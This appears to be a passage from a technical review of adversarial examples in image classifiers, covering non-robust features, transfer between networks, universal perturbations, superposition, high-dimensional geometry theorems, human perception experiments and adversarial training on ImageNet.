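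When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

The usual baseline of one in nine may be too low for the Restricted ImageNet results. Dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% on a test set that hasn't been rebalanced. Training on the shifted set doesn't favor this answer, though, because every dog image in it has another label.

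The random-label version is weaker evidence. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and because random labels are otherwise unrelated to the visible content, even a slight increase could help a classifier predict them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten robust linear features on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier trained on these features alone reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-label set and 6.81% with the shifted one. Goh compares the first figure with a total accuracy of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features may account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. They cannot account for the shifted result, because there they indicate the wrong class.

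### Why one perturbation can fool several networks

Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that fools one network by reversing those patterns should also fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the shifted dataset they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that classified ordinary test images most accurately after this training were also the ones fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

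On the full ImageNet, how well adversarial examples transfer depends heavily on the pair of networks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 classifiers from seven design families, with clean accuracy from 41.5% to 82.7%. They made adversarial examples for each network from the same 1,000 validation images and tested them on the other 17. Examples made for the VGG networks transferred well to all the other models. Most other examples transferred only within their own family, such as from one ResNet to another.

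Su and colleagues count an untargeted attack as transferring whenever the second network mislabels the image. This could inflate the transfer rate to the weakest networks, which mislabel many photographs even without an attack, so they repeated the experiment with the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. The results were consistent.

Stopping an attack early also limits transfer. The smallest perturbation that fools one network ends on that network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. The Carlini-Wagner attack can continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Su and colleagues found that a larger margin generally improved transfer but required more distortion. So a median distance of 0.09 for one ResNet-50 doesn't mean that the same perturbations would fool another network.

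The shared-feature account explains why transfer happens, and it can also explain the family pattern if similar designs learn similar features. It does not predict that VGG examples would transfer so much better than the rest.

### One pattern for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a single perturbation that changes a network's label for most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adjusts it slightly so that it does, then projects the result back to within the maximum size allowed.

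For two early ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and VGG-F, a single pattern with a limited l-infinity norm changed the label of over 90% of the 50,000 validation images, none of which were used to make it. Such a pattern can be found with few images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 500 to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports about 50% with 2,000 images.

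Universal patterns are much larger than tailored ones. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that patterns limited to 4% of the image's norm, in either l2 or l-infinity, changed about 80% of labels. For a photograph with an l2 norm of 200, the l2 limit is 8, or about 5 grey levels per value. That is about twenty times the norm of DeepFool's tailored perturbations for GoogLeNet.

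These patterns make sense if a network responds to the same faint features in every photograph, because adding the features of one class should then push many images towards that class. But the argument from linearity also implies this, since a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) built such patterns without training photographs, using only the average and range of the training images' pixel values. The patterns fooled the attacked ImageNet networks on 69.24% of images on average, and other networks on 45.13%. Universal perturbations are therefore weaker evidence for the account than the relabelled dataset is.

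### Adversarial examples that behave like bugs

The journal *Distill* published a set of replies to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows that some adversarial examples contain no pattern that another network can use. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. The attack then minimised

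L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss, f is the target network, t is the wrong class, and the fᵢ are the other ten networks. The first term draws the target network towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten on the correct label y. The perturbation therefore has to exploit a peculiarity of the target.

At an l2 budget of 2.5, five times the budget in the relabelling experiment, this attack fooled the target on 99.3% of images but transferred to a newly trained ResNet-18 on 1.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

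| Perturbations used for the training set (CIFAR-10) | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l2, ε = 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2, ε = 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When the perturbations did not transfer, the new network learned the visible content of the images and so predicted the shifted labels. Both kinds of adversarial example exist near the same photographs, and ordinary PGD tends to find the kind that contains useful features.

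Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data has no weak direction. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but after Nakkiran trained it until it memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its prediction on almost every test image.

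Engstrom and colleagues accept these results but reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs would still leave those examples. They add that a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer, as their account of transfer predicts.

They also stress that the network trained on shifted labels learned the non-robust patterns better than the visible content, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but this part of their reply is less secure. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD, the lead was small under the l2 norm and reversed under l-infinity. So non-robust features can outweigh visible ones during training, but whether they do depends on how the attacker made the perturbations.

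In the same discussion, Eric Wallace raised the possibility that the second network is simply copying the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be recovering the first one's weights. If it is copying the first network's features instead, those features must work on ordinary photographs, or the second network would fail on those photographs.

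The formal definition of a non-robust feature is the weakest part of the account. Nakkiran argues that it is empty because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can define another function that agrees with it on all real images but changes sharply between them. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a related construction that adds a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows this. But reversing only the useless part would not have taught a new network to classify real photographs, so the relabelling experiment supports a stronger claim than that non-robust features exist under the definition.

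### Whether other kinds of training use these patterns

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should help with more than predicting labels. They used three methods that learn without labels to train networks on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt to keep either robust or non-robust features. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's output and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images.

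Across these three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The contrast was sharper on Tiny ImageNet, where non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.074 with contrastive learning and 0.141 with a diffusion model. Non-robust features from networks trained without labels did not transfer to other methods either.

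Adversarial examples also transferred well among three supervised architectures, but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained by contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

This narrows the original claim without refuting it. Training without labels does little to favor faint patterns that are useful only for predicting the label, whereas training with labels does favor them, and that is the case Ilyas and colleagues set out to explain. But their account is less convincing as a description of the data alone, because the training method evidently determines which of the available patterns a network uses.

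### Many features in few directions

A newer explanation locates the fragility in how a network stores its features. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When the network reads the strength of feature j, it then gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), with the sum over all i other than j,

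where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one photograph. An attacker can instead activate many of them slightly. If 200 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading for feature j rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.

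In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using small networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable to l2 attacks. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

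Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for ImageNet. They took ResNet-18s adversarially trained at l2 budgets of up to 5 and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. (The layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.) A sparse autoencoder approximately reconstructs a layer's output from a few features in a large dictionary. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, as expected if their features overlap less. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under PGD fits the theory, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs might respond the same way to other unusual inputs.

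Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best l2 perturbation for a small linear network from the overlaps between its class directions. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example.

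Their small networks also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the features in the training data occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. Gorton and Lewis similarly propose that the perturbations in the relabelled dataset contain combinations of useful features that interfere with the target class, which would explain why another network can learn from them.

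The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the correlation in two dimensions is almost guaranteed, because there are few possible directions from one class towards another. The correlation also describes which logits an attack changes, and does not measure how much closer superposition brings the decision boundary.

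Few classifiers have such a narrow layer. A ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 logits from 2,048 numbers, so its class directions need not overlap. But networks may not use all their dimensions. In a transformer with 384 dimensions, 29 were enough to capture 95% of the variation. Stronger weight decay reduced that number to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how far a small change to the pixels can move the feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. They present this sharing, called superposition, as sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples, so both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

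Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the region of image space a standard ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one class extends along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, while natural photographs of a class vary along about 20. A region that extends in so many directions is likely to pass close to almost any photograph, whatever it shows.

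## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes the weakness unavoidable

If every class region passes close to almost every image, perhaps every classifier must be fragile. Several researchers have tried to prove this using concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. Their theorems hold for any classifier, but each depends on an assumption about the data and applies to ImageNet only to the extent that photographs satisfy that assumption.

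### Almost everything lies near the equator

A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates, one of which is its height above the equator. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical height is about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.045 in 500, and 0.0026 in the 150,528 dimensions of a ResNet-50 input. In high dimensions, nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around any equator.

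Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere and that its errors form a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, the cap begins at a height of 0.98, far from most points. When the number of dimensions n is large, the heights of points on the sphere follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. The cap then begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. A typical point is therefore very close to an error, although two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

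The cap is the best case because any other arrangement of the same errors would bring them closer to the average point. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies which shape of a given size has the smallest surroundings.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell a sphere of radius 1 from a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. With an error rate of even one in 10 million, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23, so the network was not much more fragile than its error rate required.

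The theorem limits only classifiers that make errors, so it does not rule out a robust classifier that makes none. A perfect classifier for this task just measures a point's distance from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network built from squared terms learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres.

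Real images don't spread evenly in all directions as points on a sphere do. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors containing 1% of MNIST images by placing the errors at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. So the network's fragility was not an unavoidable result of its error rate, and the same may be true of ImageNet networks.

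### Theorems about images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for images with colour values between 0 and 1. They assume that no image in a class is more than U times as likely as it would be if every value were uniformly random. Take any classifier and a class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images. The share of that class's images that it misclassifies, either at once or after a perturbation of l2 norm ε, is at least

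1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For uniformly random images, U is 1 and the share at ε = 1 is 99.97%. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the greatest possible distance between two images grows as the square root of that number. A perturbation of norm 1 is therefore a smaller fraction of that distance in larger images.

Photographs are far from random enough for the theorem's guarantee to matter. At ε = 3, the guaranteed share is above zero only if U is less than about 7 × 10²⁵. Confining one colour value to half its range doubles U, so confining 86 of the 150,528 values in this way puts a class over the limit. If every value were confined to a tenth of its range, the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 235, and no two images are more than 388 apart.

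Shafahi and colleagues agree that concentrated data can escape the limit. They compared classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have almost the same number of values per image. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which implies a smaller U. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the norm, the perturbation budget and a distribution of images that nobody knows exactly.

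Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make an assumption that suits photographs better. They suppose that a smooth function, called a generator, produces each image from d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If moving those numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, and no class contains more than half of the images, then at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

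of the images have an adversarial example within η. At η = 2L this is 83%. The d random numbers together have a typical length of √d. If the images are scaled to the same typical norm and L is 1, a perturbation of 2L is 20% of an image's norm when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators that take 100 numbers as input and compared their limit on robustness with the robustness of real networks. The table gives the perturbation size, as a percentage of the typical image norm, that is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images.

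| Dataset and network | Limit for any classifier | Result must be an image the generator can make | Any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The theorem's limit for CIFAR-10 is 500 times the distance measured for the standard wide ResNet. The limit may be loose, but the theorem does not explain why the network's distance is so much smaller.

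The last two columns suggest that much of the avoidable weakness lies in images the generator cannot make. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make, the distance in the last column becomes at least half the distance in the column before it. For the standard wide ResNet, this would raise the last column from 0.020% to about 0.3%. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a similar pattern in a controlled visual task. When they allowed only perturbed images that could occur in the task's own data, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true class boundary, where people also found the images difficult.

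Nobody knows whether a smooth generator could produce all natural photographs. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem would also apply to human vision. If people withstand small perturbations, photographs cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

Other theorems rest on assumptions about the network instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, whatever their width. Training changes the weights, so this doesn't show that every trained network must have adversarial examples.

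### What errors in random noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from errors that anyone can observe. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a photograph, and a network will misclassify some of the noisy copies. Suppose that its errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat border at distance r from the photograph. A noisy copy is an error if the noise carries it at least r towards the border. The noise along any single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is

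μ = 1 − Φ(r/σ), which gives r = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, r is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The noise vector is much longer, about 0.1 × 388 = 39 for a ResNet-50 input, because it has a component in every dimension. So a network that correctly classifies 99% of noisy copies at a distance of about 39 still has an error at a distance of 0.23. For the standard ResNet-50's median distance of 0.09, the formula predicts a 1% error rate at σ = 0.039, or about 10 grey levels.

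On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception v3 and one trained on noisy images. For each photograph, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the medians over groups of 50 images were close to the half-space prediction. For one panda photograph, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The half-space formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

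The same photograph also had an error of another class only 0.024 away. A flat border that close would make the network mislabel about 38% of the noisy copies, so the half-space model fits this photograph only if the network's error rate in noise is about that high. The agreement in the medians is better evidence than any single photograph.

Ford and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for error regions of any shape, not just those with a flat border. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). Here the assumption about the data is met exactly, because the researcher adds the noise. But the bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean photograph at their centre could in principle be further from any error.

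A network can be robust to small perturbations without being robust to noise. Adversarial training made one MNIST network resistant to small perturbations, but at σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to decision boundaries that are far from flat. One known shortcut for such a network is to turn each pixel fully black or white, which removes small changes.

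Where the half-space picture holds, an image's nearest error can be 3 away only if the network misclassifies no more than about one noisy copy in 30 trillion at σ = 0.4. An Inception v3 trained at that noise level was only 65.2% accurate on noisy test images. Certification by random noise, covered later, uses the same relation between error rate and distance in reverse, guaranteeing a minimum distance to the nearest error based on an observed error rate. The relation explains why adversarial examples are so much closer than noisy errors, but not why the network makes errors in noise at all.

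### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the network. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to c with probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with an image of uniformly random noise and repeatedly change it to raise the probability of c, clipping colour values to the valid range, until the probability passes 0.9.

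They estimate the region's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 20. The second method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a region of d dimensions, the median quotient is 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and approaches 1 as d rises. This method gives only a lower bound on the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d.

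For a standard wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while for natural images of one class it was about 10. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. The figure of over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 is also a participation ratio, measured on nine ImageNet classes with a threshold of 0.8. CLIP's regions were just as large, including the region for a caption of random letters.

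To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point in a D-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from another random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random colour values differ by a squared amount that averages 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into, nothing closes that gap, which gives the first term. In its own d directions, a random point is about √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid covers R of that. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance in their simulations fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

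Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with l-infinity robust accuracies from 0% to over 70% at a budget of 8/255. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and those regions were further from random noise. In the most robust networks, a person could recognise a horse, dog or deer in samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional regions. Samples from standard networks looked like noise. They found the same trends in ImageNet networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, where samples from the more robust networks showed textures and parts of objects.

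### Whether high dimension is the cause

The correlation is strong, but dimension alone does not determine distance, even in the ellipsoid formula. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 in the CIFAR-10 cube would be about 21.6 from a random point, hardly closer than a region with 20 dimensions. The simulated squared distance of 50 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 7, while SuperDeepFool fooled a standard wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a median perturbation of 0.10. The comparison is uneven because the attack could target any wrong class and only had to cross the border, but the shape and size of the regions probably account for much of the 70-fold difference.

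Sampling from noise causes a more serious difficulty. If a network is fragile, a tiny change can turn random noise into a confident "cat", so the samples are almost identical to the starting noise. Uniform noise varies equally in every dimension. With a million samples, the number Salvatore and colleagues used, the participation ratio of pure noise would be about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. The figures for the standard networks are nearly identical. These figures show that the region comes close to points all over image space, but this is the same fact as the short distance from noise to the region, so it can't independently explain that distance.

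The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the correlation. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give the correct class a probability of 60 to 70% on test images they classify correctly, while standard ones often give it 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes most ordinary photographs of the class for a robust network but includes them for a standard one. Reaching 0.9 from noise also takes more optimization in a less confident network, which would by itself increase the distance and reduce the variety of the samples. Setting each network's threshold to its usual confidence on photographs would test how much of the correlation remains.

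Salvatore and colleagues checked whether distance from noise can stand in for distance from real images. They started with photographs of other classes and moved them into each network's "truck" region. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two correlated closely across networks. This supports using noise to rank networks, but the check covered only one class, and the distances measure how far the inputs moved to reach high confidence, not the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

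None of this shows whether lower dimension causes robustness or results from it. Adversarial training pushes class borders away from the training images, which could shrink the regions as a side effect. Showing that dimension itself matters would require reducing it without adversarial training and finding that attacks then needed larger perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of their 18 networks was trained to reduce it.

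### Human vision as a counterexample

Human vision is the simplest reason to doubt that such fragility is unavoidable. A theorem that covered every classifier of photographs would also have to cover people, who don't mistake a retriever for a microwave after a change of a third of a grey level. However, experiments have begun to find limits to human vision too.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns. The viewers had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, using an added input layer that blurs images towards the edges, as the eye does. They allowed changes of up to 32 grey levels, which on a 224 by 224 image is an l2 norm of up to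 49.

People made more errors on these images than on clean ones or on images with the same pattern added upside down, so the loss of image quality does not fully explain the extra errors. When the image showed neither of the two options, people chose the one the perturbation targeted more often than chance. With unlimited time, viewers generally still saw the original object.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects when they used adversarially trained networks to generate the perturbations. They perturbed images to change the answers of standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, then asked people online to sort the images into nine broad categories. With perturbations of norm 30 from a network trained at an l2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. Perturbations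 of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect. The robust network's perturbations could also steer people to a chosen category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so rushed viewing doesn't explain the result. But people may not have been wrong. A norm of 30 is about 20 grey levels per value, enough to draw visible fur or a beak, and an image with a dog's face drawn into it may fairly count as a dog. For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130.

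These experiments give only upper bounds on human robustness, because we can't compute gradients for the human brain. People needed roughly twice the perturbation that the robust network did, but a better guide might find smaller changes that work. Even so, a norm of 30 is more than 300 times the median norm needed to fool a standard ResNet-50.

Adversarially trained networks are a second counterexample at small budgets. The ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 3 withstands most of the attacks at 0.5 that fool the standard one, although both classify images with the same number of dimensions. But it is much less accurate on clean images, so it doesn't show that a classifier can be both robust and as accurate as a standard one. Human vision is better evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible, at least for broad categories like "dog" and "bird", since people in the experiments didn't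 have to tell 120 breeds of dog apart.

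## Adversarial training on ImageNet

The ResNet-50 that withstands most attacks at an l2 budget of 0.5 has the same layers as the standard one and differs only in its training. Each step of adversarial training perturbs the images to make the current network misclassify them, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. Athalye and colleagues found two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, and both used adversarial training.

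### The objective and the training loop

Standard training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ) over images x and their labels y. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so a few steps of PGD stand in for it. Salman and colleagues trained their l2 networks on ImageNet this way, with 512 images in each batch. The loop for one batch is:

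1. Load the images and their labels, and start each perturbation δ at zero or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each perturbed image.
3. Move δ a distance of 2ε/3 along that gradient, and project it back if it has left the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until δ has made three moves.
5. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights.
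6. Update the weights, discard the perturbations and load the next batch.

Training has to compute a new perturbation each time it uses an image, because one that fooled the network earlier may no longer work after the weights change. The attack's three steps have a total length of 2ε, more than enough to reach the surface of the ε-ball from its centre.

Salman and colleagues trained their networks from random weights for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. They trained a separate network for each value of ε, from 0.01 to 5. The smallest value is far below 0.09, the median distance that fools a standard ResNet-50, and the largest allows a change of 3.3 grey levels per value in the image. The loss in clean accuracy grows with ε, from almost nothing at 0.01 to about 20 points at 5.

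### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation is enough

Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 in a book on allocating weapons. If δ* is the perturbation with the highest loss, the gradient of the maximum is simply the gradient of the loss at δ*:

∇θ [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ] = ∇θ L(x + δ*, y; θ).

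A small change in the weights affects the maximum loss by changing the loss at δ* and by moving δ* itself. The second effect vanishes for very small changes because δ* already maximizes the loss over the ball, and the ball does not depend on the weights.

For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, we can check by hand that holding the worst perturbation fixed gives the correct gradient for training. The classifier's margin on an image is y(w·x), and the loss rises as the margin falls. The worst perturbation is δ* = −yεw/‖w‖, which lowers the margin to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖. The gradient of this reduced margin with respect to w is yx − εw/‖w‖. Differentiating y w·(x + δ*) with δ* held fixed gives yx + yδ*, which is the same vector. During training, the term −εw/‖w‖ pushes w towards zero, so the classifier has to raise its margin without raising ‖w‖, the norm of the margin's gradient with respect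 to x. The ratio of the margin to this norm determines the distance to a flat decision boundary.

The theorem is only a guide for deep networks. Salman and colleagues state it for functions that are convex in the weights, which a network's loss is not. It would also hold for a smooth loss with a single worst perturbation, but a ReLU network's loss has a kink wherever a ReLU switches on or off. An image may also have two equally bad perturbations in different directions, and then an update that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other.

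The larger gap is that three steps of PGD may not find the maximum loss. The update then lowers the loss at the point PGD found, which doesn't guarantee a lower loss at the worst point. The case for adversarial training on ImageNet therefore rests on experiments, in which much stronger attacks find far fewer errors in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

### The cost, and free adversarial training

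Each gradient takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass. Standard training computes one gradient per image per epoch, and an attack of K steps adds K more, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation. Salman and colleagues' recipe therefore needs about 461 million forward passes and as many backward passes, equivalent to 360 epochs of standard training.

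Early ImageNet experiments cost far more. According to Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, one team trained against 30-step attacks on 128 graphics processors, at 31 times the cost of standard training. Their own method makes a single backward pass do two jobs. The pass that computes the gradient for the weights already runs through every layer, and carrying it on to the image adds little work. Their loop is:

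1. Load a batch and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, keeping the gradients for both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient and δ with the second, then clip δ to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had m updates, then move to the next batch and keep δ as its starting point.

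The trainer repeats each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes matches standard training. The drawbacks are that the network returns to each batch less often and that the perturbation is always one weight update out of date.

With a ResNet-50 and an l-infinity budget of 2/255, m = 4 worked best, giving 43.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 64.4% clean accuracy. At m = 8, these fell to 40.0% and 58.1%.

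With a ResNet-50 at 4/255, free adversarial training was faster than ordinary adversarial training with two attack steps, but less accurate. It reached 31.8% accuracy under PGD and 60.2% on clean images after 50 hours on four GPUs, while two-step training reached 36.3% and 64.1% in 174 hours. A ResNet-152 trained by the free method came within half a point of both of the two-step accuracies in roughly 120 hours, but a larger network also needs more computation for each prediction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, free training matched seven-step training at about 46% robust accuracy in a seventh of the time.

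### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

Fast adversarial training takes a single attack step from a random point in the ball of allowed perturbations. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) estimate that it takes about 1.5 times as much computation as standard training in practice. Their ResNet-50, trained for 100 epochs with perturbations of up to 4/255, had 68.8% accuracy on clean images and 33.0% under a 200-step PGD attack.

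Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting. Partway through a run, sometimes within one epoch, accuracy under multi-step PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training rises sharply. The training loss falls at the same time, so monitoring it alone does not reveal the failure.

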